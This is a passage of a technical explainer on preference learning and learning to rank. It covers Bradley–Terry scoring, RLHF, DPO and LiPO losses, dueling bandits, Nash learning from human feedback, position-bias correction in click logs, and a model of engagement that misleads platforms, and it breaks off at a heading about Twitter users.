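# Preference learning and learning to rank from human feedback: recommender systems and AI alignment

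## How do ranking methods learn from human feedback, and where do AI models use them?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that uses people's choices, ratings or rankings to predict which options they prefer. Learning to rank, a closely related field, trains models to put items in a useful order for a given query or user. Commercial search engines adopted learned ranking in the early 2000s, and recommender systems, which pick videos, products or news for each user, also rely on it. Chatbot developers now use much of the same mathematics to make language models more likely to give answers that people like.

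All of these systems have to infer what a person wants from two kinds of limited signal. Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-up under a video or a choice between two chatbot answers shown side by side. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a system infers a preference, such as watching a video to the end, or asking a chatbot the same question again in other words, which suggests that the first answer failed. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful, and both kinds contain systematic errors.

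In July 2024 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted a workshop in Vienna on modelling such signals for alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. In their overview for ICML (2024), the organisers criticised current methods for relying on "highly questionable assumptions" about what human feedback means, such as that people act rationally, that their feedback is unbiased, and that everyone gives similar feedback and holds similar opinions. ICML's *call for papers* (2024) listed ranking in a single line, "Preference Learning, Learning to Rank (Recommendation Systems, ...)", alongside topics such as robotics, behavioural economics and the training of language models. ICML's *call for papers* (2025), for the second edition, kept that line and added AI-generated feedback to the topics.

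### From comparisons to scores

People often find it easier to pick the better of two things than to grade each one. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, turns such picks into scores. It gives every item i a score s_i and sets the chance that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

If two items have equal scores, each has a 0.5 chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 0.73 chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 0.88. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

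The model gives each item only one score, so the workshop's complaint applies to it. If half the users love answer A and hate answer B, while the other half feel the reverse, the fitted gap between the two scores is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared either way.

Developers of language models use this formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fine-tune a model on example answers to get a reference model. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would judge an output. They usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model toward outputs with high rewards, with a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the reference model. Even when people provide more than pairwise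 comparisons, developers tend to reduce the data to pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) gives the example of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, whose developers collected rankings of several answers per prompt and then split each ranking into all the pairs it implied.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It works because the final step of RLHF has an exact solution. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability. At the optimum, the reward equals

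β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so it can't be computed in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards. Bradley–Terry depends only on that difference, so the language model's own probabilities can replace the reward model.

### Three losses on one list

A loss is the number that training minimizes. If three answers, A, B and C, have quality labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model scores them 1, 2 and 0, the model wrongly ranks B first.

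A pointwise loss compares each item's score with its label separately. With squared error, the total loss is 0.01 + 2.25 + 0.01 = 2.27.

A pairwise loss is computed over every pair in which item i has a higher label than item j. The logistic version adds up log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))), which is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that the better item wins. The misordered pair A–B contributes 1.31, while A–C and B–C, which the model orders correctly, contribute 0.31 and 0.13.

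A listwise loss is computed from the whole list at once. A common one uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. It picks a winner from the full list with probability proportional to exp(s), then picks a runner-up from the remaining items in the same way, and so on. Here the model gives A a 0.24 chance of coming first and B a 0.88 chance of beating C for second place. The correct order therefore has probability 0.22, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 1.53.

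Now let the scores change to 3, 2 and 1, which puts the answers in the right order.

| Loss | Scores 1, 2, 0 (B wrongly first) | Scores 3, 2, 1 (correct order) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, squared error | 2.27 | 7.47 |
| Pairwise, logistic | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Listwise, Plackett–Luce | 1.53 | 0.72 |

The pointwise loss more than triples although the order is now perfect, because the scores have moved further from the labels. This penalty makes little sense for search results, where users see only the order. Microsoft researchers built RankNet on the pairwise logistic loss in 2005, and it powered Bing when the search engine launched in 2009.

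### Treating answers as search results

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) formalises the connection between search and chatbots. It treats the prompt as the query, the candidate answers as the documents, and s = β log(π/π_ref) as an answer's relevance score. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the pairwise logistic loss is then log(1 + exp(−(s_w − s_l))), which is exactly the DPO loss. RankNet minimises the same function, so the novelty of DPO lies in where the score comes from.

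Before training starts, the model equals its reference, so every score is zero and each answer in a pair has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.05. At that value, to create a score gap of 1, training must multiply the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's by e^20, or about 485 million. Small changes per token can achieve this because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If both answers have 100 tokens, it is enough to raise each token's probability by roughly 10% in the preferred answer and lower it by roughly 10% in the rejected one.

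Liu and colleagues objected that DPO, viewed as a ranking loss, uses only the order of the answers, as does the Plackett–Luce loss. An order-only loss treats a list of answers labeled (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) the same as one labeled (0.51, 0.50, 0.49), even though the first list contains an excellent answer and a terrible one, while the three answers in the second hardly differ.

Their remedy, LiPO-λ, comes from a line of search-engine research that began with LambdaRank in 2006. It keeps the logistic loss for each pair but multiplies it by a "lambda weight":

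|G_i − G_j| × |1/D(i) − 1/D(j)|, with G_i = 2^(label of i) − 1 and D(i) = log(1 + rank of i).

G measures how much an answer is worth, and D discounts positions further down the list. The ranks come from the model's current scores, so the weights change during training. If the model currently ranks both lists correctly and logarithms are base 2, the position factor for the first and last items is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in either list. The difference in G is 0.979 in the first list and 0.0196 in the second, which gives weights of 0.49 and 0.0098. The same pair of positions therefore counts about fifty times as much in the list where the answers differ substantially. Within the first list, the top pair (0.21) also counts about four times as much as the bottom pair (0.053), since mistakes near the top matter more.

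All this assumes that the labels deserve to be taken literally. If whatever produced them is overconfident, the lambda weight passes the overconfidence on.

To compare the losses, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model (770 million parameters) on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and holding helpful dialogues. For each prompt they sampled eight answers. An 11-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, compared the answers in pairs, and each answer's label was its average chance of winning. They used the same labelled lists to train with every loss. The figures below are win rates against the reference answers in the datasets, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge.

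| Loss | Summaries (%) | Dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, squared error | 39.9 | 22.0 |
| Pointwise, cross-entropy | 49.3 | 25.7 |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO on all pairs) | 67.1 | 44.8 |
| Listwise Plackett–Luce | 67.1 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 |

The largest gap by far is between the pointwise losses and the rest. This fits the derivation of DPO, where the unknown Z(x) cancels when a loss compares answers, which a pointwise loss never does. Using lists instead of pairs did not improve results under Plackett–Luce. LiPO-λ led by three points on dialogue, but its lead of about one point on summaries is within the margin of error.

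LiPO-λ did better with human raters, who saw three answers and chose the best. For summaries, they chose LiPO-λ 40% of the time, pairwise DPO 19% and Plackett–Luce 16%. For dialogue, they chose them 27%, 20% and 20% of the time, and the rest were ties. Another test used human rankings from the OpenAssistant dataset. LiPO-λ also beat pairwise DPO there, by 27.1% to 25.5%, a lead of two or three prompts out of 155.

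### Later evidence on training with lists

Ranked training is still a minority practice, and Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, describe it as underexplored next to the simpler pairwise methods. They also ran one of the cleaner comparisons, training DPO and its listwise Plackett–Luce version for the same number of steps on rankings of five answers. They used Spearman correlation to measure how well each model's probabilities reproduced the target order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A model with half a billion parameters scored 0.03 before this training, 0.100 after pairwise DPO and slightly higher, 0.113, after the listwise version. Changing the loss helped more. Their own ranked loss, which pushes apart the distributions of higher-ranked and lower-ranked answers, reached 0.165.

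Tang and Feng report larger gains, though much of the improvement seems to go with longer answers. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and scored it on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4-Turbo. The model won 40.2% of the comparisons when trained with DPO and 53.0% when trained with their best method, which learns from the top two answers out of five. That method also replaces the Bradley–Terry choice model with Mallows-RMJ, in which the better of two answers wins with a fixed probability however large the gap in quality. Using Mallows-RMJ with plain pairs gave a win rate of 48.7%, which accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. When the benchmark corrects for the length of the answers, the best method wins 41.9%, compared with 41.2% for DPO.

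The same experiments are evidence against collecting longer rankings. Asking for the top three or four answers out of five did slightly worse on AlpacaEval 2 than asking for the top two, and Tang and Feng suspect that the order of the weaker answers is mostly noise. Training DPO on every pair implied by the top-two ranking lowered its win rate to 38.5% and its length-corrected win rate to 33.0%. In the LiPO experiments, extra pairs had helped DPO. The two studies used different models and labels, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

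When two programs tie, for example by both passing seven of ten tests, a loss that requires a strict order must arbitrarily rank one above the other. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, avoids this by grouping equally good answers and comparing them only with answers from worse groups. It reports better results than pairwise and listwise training on mathematics and programming problems. Its criticism about ties applies to the Plackett–Luce loss but seems less fair to LiPO-λ, whose formula already skips any pair with equal labels.

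Theoretical results do not clearly favor Plackett–Luce or Bradley–Terry either. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning rewards with vision-language models, Lee, Yi and Oh showed that longer rankings can reduce the number of samples Plackett–Luce needs, but they also found that splitting the rankings into Bradley–Terry pairs can be faster and work better in practice. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that Plackett–Luce is more robust than Bradley–Terry when preferences are nearly certain, although both become fragile in that case.

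Other researchers have borrowed the overall design of search engines. A search engine typically runs a fast retriever to collect candidate documents and then a slower reranker to order them. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats the language model as the retriever and the reward model as the reranker. This describes best-of-N sampling well, where a chatbot drafts several answers and a reward model picks one. The paper's training method improved AlpacaEval 2 results by a relative 38.9%, but it combined ranking losses with harder rejected examples and larger pools of candidates, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the losses alone. The loss labeled LambdaRank in the paper also omits the lambda weight, which makes it the ordinary pairwise logistic loss over all pairs. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) keeps the weight and applies it to alignment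 across languages.

Ranking also plays a part in training reasoning models through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model samples a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward is standardised by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Answers that beat the average become more likely. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, points out that training then depends on whether the reward model orders the group correctly, and that any inversion pushes the language model the wrong way. Standardising also discards the overall size of the gaps between rewards, which is an old objection to order-only losses. Rewards of (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49) both become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so a reward model that has sorted three near-identical answers by chance moves the language model as much as one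 that has told a good answer from a terrible one.

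## How should a system choose which options to compare?

The losses in the previous section apply to comparisons that have already been collected. The choice of which comparisons to collect affects how many are needed and sometimes even which option ranks first. Search engineers faced this problem early because they tested new rankings on real users as they searched.

### Two rankings on one page

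Interleaving compares two search rankings by merging them into a single results page and counting clicks as votes. In the "team draft" version, each round adds one document from each ranking, the highest that isn't already on the page, and a coin toss decides which ranking goes first. Suppose ranking X orders the documents 1, 2, 3 and ranking Y orders them 2, 4, 1. If X goes first in the first round and Y in the second, the page shows document 1 (from X), 2 (from Y), 4 (from Y) and 3 (from X). If a user clicks on 2 and 4, that counts as two votes for Y. Both rankings have an equal chance at the top slots, so position bias (the tendency of higher items to attract more clicks) roughly cancels out.

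In 2008 Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims tested whether clicks could show which search rankings were better. They damaged the rankings produced by the search engine of arXiv.org, an online archive of scientific papers, for example by shuffling the top results, so they knew in advance which version was better. They then served the versions to ordinary visitors. At the sample sizes available, eight measures that score each ranking on its own, including the number of clicks and how often users reworded a query, did not reliably reflect the rankings' quality, but two forms of interleaving did. The study covered one academic site, but *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012) extended the analysis to two major commercial search engines.

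### Dueling bandits and regret

An interleaved page compares one pair of rankings. A company with dozens of candidate rankings has to plan many such comparisons, and it wants to find the best ranking without showing many users bad results. Yue and Joachims (2009) formalized this problem in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. In each round, the system picks two options and observes only which one wins. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In a dueling bandit, the gambler sees only which of two machines did better.

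Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, studied the case of a fixed list of K options. The win rates then form a preference matrix, in which the entry p_ij is the chance that option i beats option j. Here is an invented one for three options:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

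A beats both rivals, so A counts as the best option. The regret of a round in which the system shows options i and j is A's average advantage over the two:

regret = ½ [(p_Ai − ½) + (p_Aj − ½)].

Showing B and C gives a regret of 0.05, and showing A and B gives 0.025. (Yue and Joachims add the two advantages instead of averaging them, which doubles every figure.) Regret reaches zero only when the system compares A with itself, but the result of that comparison is random and provides no information. A good algorithm therefore has to keep comparing inferior options until it has enough evidence, and then stop.

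A real ranking function may have hundreds of adjustable weights, which gives infinitely many options, too many to list their win rates in a table. Yue and Joachims' algorithm for this case nudges the current weights in a random direction, compares the nudged version with the current one, and takes a step in that direction if the nudged version wins. They proved that total regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the bound on average regret per round halves each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. The proof assumes that a hidden quality score with a single peak determines every win rate, much as in the Bradley–Terry model.

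### How RUCB picks a pair

Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), which Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, works with a fixed list of options and needs no hidden score. It assumes only that one option beats every rival more than half the time. Round t has four steps:

1. For every pair, compute an optimistic win rate for i against j. This is i's share of wins in their n duels so far, plus a bonus of √(α ln t / n), where the constant α sets the degree of optimism. Pairs that have never met get a value high enough to keep both options in play.
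2. Find the options whose optimistic win rate is at least 0.5 against every rival, and pick one at random as the possible champion. If no option qualifies, pick any option at random.
3. As challenger, pick the option with the highest optimistic win rate against the champion. The champion's win rate against itself stays fixed at 0.5, so it rarely faces itself while any rival might still beat it.
4. Show the two options and record the winner.

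Zoghi and colleagues set α to 0.51 in their tests. At that value, an option that has lost 60 of 100 duels with a rival by round 1,000 has an optimistic win rate of 0.40 + 0.19 = 0.59, so it stays a candidate. If it has lost 600 of 1,000 by round 10,000, the bonus has shrunk to 0.07 and the total is 0.47, so it drops out. It can return, because the bonus grows slowly with t while the two options aren't compared, but in this case that would take until about round 330 million. Near-ties take far more duels to settle. Excluding an option that loses 51% of its duels at round 10,000 would take about 47,000 duels, which is more than the number of rounds so far. But showing users an option that is almost as good as the best does them little harm.

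In the tests, RUCB had to find the best of up to 64 ranking signals, such as PageRank, using clicks from a simulated user. In the long run it accumulated between a fifth and a tenth of the regret of Condorcet SAVAGE, the strongest earlier method, and it reached higher accuracy in roughly 20% of the time. Zoghi and colleagues also proved that regret eventually grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. But at α = 0.51, with 16 options and 90% confidence, the theorem's formula puts the start of that guarantee beyond round 10^250, so the case for using that setting rests on the simulations.

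### When "best" is ambiguous

RUCB searches for the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every rival head to head. In the matrix above, that is A. But the Borda winner, the option with the highest average win rate, is B (0.70, compared with 0.55 for A and 0.25 for C).

Ordinary users' preferences can produce such numbers. Suppose A is a concise answer, B is a detailed one, and C is B with an obvious mistake added. Slightly more than half of users want brevity, the rest want detail even with a mistake, and nearly all prefer B to C.

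A Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce this pattern. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 96% of the time. When fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, it gives B the highest score and predicts that B beats A 61% of the time, although A wins 55% of their comparisons. More data of the same kind won't fix the error. But if the developers leave out the comparisons between B and C, the same model ranks A first. The winner therefore depends on which pairs are compared, and a chatbot trained with the resulting reward model would learn to favor that winner.

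Zoghi and colleagues prefer the Condorcet winner, A, because users choose A over B, and how either compares with C is irrelevant to that choice. That seems right when C is just a degraded copy of B. It is less obvious when C is a serious alternative, since 45% of users prefer C to A and only 5% prefer C to B.

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) raises a further objection to the Borda winner, that it depends on duplicates. If the pool held eight identical copies of A instead of one, A would overtake B on average win rate even though no one's preferences had changed. Language models often give several near-identical answers to the same prompt, so developers who sample answers and compare them all could run into this problem.

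### Cycles and random mixes

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use the classic example of three equally large groups of annotators who rank three answers as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Each annotator is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, a limitation of reward models that *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) treats formally. A Bradley–Terry model puts A first if the developers collect only A–B and B–C comparisons, but B first if they collect only B–C and C–A comparisons.

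How often a Condorcet winner exists depends on the setting. In the RUCB tests, which used 64 ranking signals, more than 97% of the possible subsets of any given size had one. Dudík and colleagues repeated the exercise with 136 rankers from another dataset and simulated users who were browsing a broad topic. In that setting, the chance of a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the number of rankers grew.

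Their solution is to let the system choose at random, with carefully set probabilities. A von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities w_a, one for each option a, such that the mix wins at least half the time against any single option b:

Σ_a w_a p_ab ≥ ½ for every b.

In the three-group example, showing each answer a third of the time has this property. Against A, the mix wins with probability ⅓ × (½ + ⅓ + ⅔) = ½, and the same holds against B and C. Such a mix always exists because trying to beat an unknown opponent is a symmetric zero-sum game, like rock–paper–scissors, and John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees a strategy for such games that doesn't lose on average. When there is a Condorcet winner, the mix puts all its weight on that option. The mixes also tend to use few options. Among more than a million matrices that Dudík and colleagues sampled from the ranking data, none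 needed more than five, and the vast majority needed one or three.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Eight years later, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to language-model training. It replaced the reward model of RLHF with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. It then trained the language model toward a Nash equilibrium, where no rival model's answers would win more than half the time. The training objective penalizes both the model and its rival for drifting from the reference model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) equates this goal with a von Neumann winner, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses that name for its own equilibrium, crediting Dudík and colleagues.

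Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash equilibrium reflects a divided population better than a reward model does. Suppose the three groups above make up 34%, 33% and 33% of annotators. If each pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry gives A a marginally higher score than B or C. Without a drift penalty, RLHF would produce A every time, although 66% of annotators prefer C to A. The equilibrium stays close to an even split, with 34% A, 32% B and 34% C.

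The mix may not make users happier overall. Always answering A gives one group its favourite every time, while the mix gives every group its favourite about a third of the time, so the share of people who get their favourite hardly changes. Pásztor and colleagues object that random answers are undesirable where consistency matters. They train a second policy that sees the first answer and proposes one that would beat it, so a dissatisfied user can ask again and move around the cycle. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, these second answers consistently beat those from RLHF and Nash baselines.

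Nash learning also requires a choice of what to compare, because the model in training needs an opponent. Munos and colleagues tried several opponents on a summarisation task, with PaLM 2 as the judge. A model trained against its fixed starting version won only 14.8% of comparisons with an RLHF baseline. Training against its current self raised this to 48.9%, and training against a blend of the two, with one eighth of the weight on the starting version, raised it to 59.8%. Munos and colleagues warn that this doesn't show Nash learning is better than RLHF, since the two approaches learned from different judges and neither was carefully tuned. The comparison among opponents is more reliable, and the choice of opponent clearly affected the results.

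### Low regret or few labels

Dueling bandits and RLHF both learn from which option wins in a pair, but often with different goals. When a search engine or chatbot experiments on live users, each bad option makes somebody's search or conversation worse, and regret is the total of this harm. A paid annotator loses little by reading a bad answer. Developers mainly pay for labels, so they want an accurate model from as few labels as possible and can show terrible answers whenever that helps. RUCB ends up comparing the best option with itself, which is ideal for live users but would waste an annotation budget.

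For live users, low regret over the long run may still not be enough, because the worst experiments tend to come early. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, add a safety rule based on a trusted existing system, the baseline. They score each option by its chance of beating the best one available, so the best option itself scores 0.5. At every point in time, the running total of scores, counting only the better option in each pair shown, must stay above a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's total. (This α is a tolerance for risk and has nothing to do with RUCB's.)

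If the baseline scores 0.27 and α is 0.1, the system has to average at least 0.243. A pair whose better option scores 0.12 falls 0.123 short, while a round that includes the baseline earns a surplus of at least 0.027, so five such rounds make up for one bad pair. In those rounds, the algorithms of Deb and colleagues pair the baseline with whichever promising option would be most informative, since the system would learn nothing from comparing the baseline with itself. In simulations, these algorithms always followed the rule, while the same algorithms without it broke it in early rounds in nearly all settings. Adding the rule increased regret moderately. The rule protects the average user more than any particular one, since it allows an occasional bad pair once the surplus is large enough, and it ignores the worse option in each pair.

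### Which comparisons teach the most

Developers who pay per label often get little information for their money, because annotators' choices are predictable. Under Bradley–Terry, the information that one comparison gives about the gap between two scores is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the favourite wins. This is 0.25 for an even contest. When the gap is 6, the favourite wins 99.75% of the time and the information falls to 0.0025, so measuring the gap equally well takes about a hundred times as many labels. A reward model that wrongly put the gap at 8 would predict 0.3 upsets per thousand comparisons instead of 2.5, and a few hundred labels would rarely reveal the mistake.

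Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, call this effect saturation. Because of it, earlier guarantees for flexible reward models included a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores. Their algorithm first picks the answer with the highest estimated reward. It then picks an opponent that also scores well and whose gap to the first answer varies across the reward functions that still fit the data. They proved that, with this choice of opponent, the exponential factor affects only a part of the regret that grows logarithmically with time, so it matters less the longer the algorithm runs. The proof assumes that Bradley–Terry holds, which rules out cases like the concise and detailed answers above.

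Comparing two evenly matched answers isn't always useful, since they may be identical. A useful pair differs in some way that the reward model hasn't yet learned to score. *Optimal Design for Human Feedback*, which Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues presented at a 2024 ICML workshop, uses this idea to choose which lists of answers people should label. The method describes each answer by a vector of numerical features, x, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. When people rank the answers in a list, the list contributes an information matrix, the sum of (x_j − x_k)(x_j − x_k)ᵀ over its pairs of answers. The method gives each list a share of the labels, chosen to maximise the determinant of the combined matrix. This determinant is small if the labelled pairs differ little along some direction in the feature space.

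Suppose a reward model has two weights to learn, one for length and one for accuracy. Developers have 100 lists of answers. In 99 of them the answers differ only in length, and in the other they differ only in accuracy. If the developers spread 1,000 labels evenly across the lists, only ten labels concern accuracy. The optimal design assigns 500 labels to the accuracy list, because the other 99 lists all provide information about the same weight.

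The plan depends only on the features, so developers can compute it before collecting any labels, which suits large batches of paid work. For the same reason, it can't account for saturation. The method scores a comparison between two very different answers as highly informative even if every annotator would pick the same one.

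## What do clicks and ratings reveal about what people want?

Ranking losses and dueling bandits treat the option a user picks as the one the user prefers. Outside controlled comparisons, this assumption is often wrong, for two unrelated reasons. People can click only on what they see, so a good result far down the page gets few clicks. People also sometimes click on things they would rather not have been shown, or keep watching for longer than they meant to. A company can measure how often users look at each position on the page and correct for it, but it can't tell from click data alone which clicks people regret.

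### Correcting for position

Interleaving deals with position bias during a live test, but in the logs of ordinary searches, everyone saw the same ranking. One early remedy was to treat a click on the fourth result as a preference for it over the three skipped results above it. Such preferences always favor a lower result over a higher one, so models trained on them tended to reverse the ranking.

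*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) instead uses inverse propensity weighting, a technique from causal inference. The method divides clicks by the propensity, which is the chance that a user looked at the position where an item appeared. Suppose item A appears where users always look and is clicked in 30% of its showings, while item B appears where users look 20% of the time and is clicked in 10% of its showings. A scores 0.30/1 = 0.30 and B scores 0.10/0.2 = 0.50, so B is probably the better item even though its click rate is a third of A's.

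To train a ranking model, the method adds up, over all logged clicks,

(rank that the new model gives the clicked item) / (propensity of the position where the user clicked it),

and looks for the model with the lowest total. A click at B's position counts five times, which makes up on average for the four users in five who never looked there. Items without clicks don't enter the sum, so the method never has to guess whether a user rejected an item or simply missed it.

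The simplest version of the correction relies on the assumption that whether people look at a result depends only on its rank, and not on its size, picture or neighbours. It also leaves out trust bias, the tendency to click a top result because the search engine put it there. Every relevant item must have some chance of being seen, since no weight can recover clicks from a page that nobody opens. If users mistakenly click irrelevant results at some constant rate wherever they appear, the estimated losses are wrong, but with enough data the best model still has the lowest estimated loss.

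To estimate the propensities, Joachims and colleagues ran a small experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one at a random rank between 1 and 21. Since the document stayed the same, any change in its click rate had to come from its position. The lowest propensity was about 0.12 relative to the top slot, so they gave a click at that rank roughly eight times the weight of a click at the top. They then used about 7,200 clicks to train one model with the weights and one without, and compared the two by interleaving their results. The model trained with the weights won 95 searches, lost 60 and tied 102.

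Large weights can let a few stray clicks low on the page dominate the training data. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, the uncorrected model did better when clicks were scarce. With more clicks, the corrected model kept improving while the uncorrected one hardly changed, because more data doesn't remove a systematic error. Overestimating a small propensity did little harm, but underestimating it could do a lot, which is a good reason to cap the weights.

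### Corrections on Baidu's search logs

Most evidence for such corrections comes from simulations, in which researchers generate the clicks themselves. The Chinese search engine Baidu provided a harder test by releasing logs of 1.2 billion search sessions, along with expert relevance ratings for about 7,000 queries. In the tests published with the logs, four standard corrections barely helped. But a random ordering of the test documents would have beaten every model, so the poor results may have had another cause.

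In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) cleaned the data and reran the comparison. They estimated position bias with four methods, which gave broadly similar results: the bias was strong and concentrated at the top. They then trained six language models from scratch on the clicks. The table below reports ranking quality as discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results, which adds up the experts' ratings with less weight for lower positions. The "two-tower" correction fits one score for relevance and one for position, and the dual learning algorithm estimates relevance and propensities together.

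| Training method | Ranking quality (higher is better) | Click prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, uncorrected | 7.25 | 0.227 |
| Pointwise, two-tower | 7.46 | 0.218 |
| Pointwise, inverse propensity weighting | 6.30 | 0.222 |
| Listwise, uncorrected | 8.48 | – |
| Listwise, inverse propensity weighting | 7.45 | – |
| Listwise, dual learning algorithm | 7.80 | – |

Both pointwise corrections made click predictions more accurate, so they captured something real about how people use the page. Yet inverse propensity weighting lowered ranking quality below that of a random order, which scores about 6.7, and the best model used no correction. When Hager and colleagues trained smaller models on precomputed features, the corrections made little difference, and the choice of loss mattered much more. BM25, a simple formula based on the words that a query and a document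 share, ranked the documents better than every click-trained model, including those that used the BM25 score as an input.

This result has several possible explanations. The models learned from results in the top ten, but the experts also rated documents from much further down, and only 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training data for the smaller models. Real users may also behave in more complicated ways than the position model allows. Most important here, experts and users may disagree about what is relevant. Joachims and colleagues relied on users' clicks on interleaved results, while the Baidu test relied on experts, who have to guess what a stranger meant by a query. Baidu's users might have liked the corrected rankings more than the experts did, but nobody can tell from these logs. The test does show that better click prediction is not proof of better search results, at least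 by the experts' standard. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) uses a subset of the Baidu data to test a correction with query-level propensities.

### When people do what they don't want

Even a perfect correction for position shows only what people would click if they saw everything. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping the bowl will go away.

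Their model splits a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". The user views a stream of items, such as short videos. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q. While it is interested, each item is worth v on average, but viewing it means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once system 2 loses interest, the user would like to leave, but with probability p the latest item appeals to system 1 and the user views another without thinking. These extra items bring no benefit, and the user still gives up W for each one.

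System 2's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and system 1 adds another p/(1 − p). This gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the utility would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user never opens the app, so both quantities are zero. With W = 1 and v = 2, two different changes to the content can double the session length:

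| Content | q | p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.90 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |

A platform that records only session length can't tell the last two rows apart. This is true even though the platform in the model wants its users to be happy, because it takes long sessions as a sign that they are. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if such a platform can change only p, the value of p that maximises session length leaves users with a utility of exactly zero. If p rises any further, users quit altogether, so the platform sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse without warning.

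Compelling content isn't always bad in this model. Suppose that videos which are harder to stop watching are also somewhat better, so that v = 2 + 0.4p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lifts utility from 10 to 11, and session length rises by the same amount. Beyond that point, utility falls while sessions keep getting longer. At p ≈ 0.93, the average session is almost 24 items long and utility has fallen to zero. An experiment that raised p from 0 to 0.5 would therefore support using session length as a goal, but the same experiment at higher values of p would be misleading because sessions would lengthen as utility fell.

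Return visits carry some information that session length lacks, since system 2 decides whether to open the app. But in the model people come back whenever their expected utility is above zero, so a return visit doesn't distinguish a utility of 1 from 20. The model also treats system 2's judgment as the user's real preference, which fits regretted binges well but fits less well when someone enjoys an hour of silly videos and later feels they ought to have read a book.

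### Asking Twitter users

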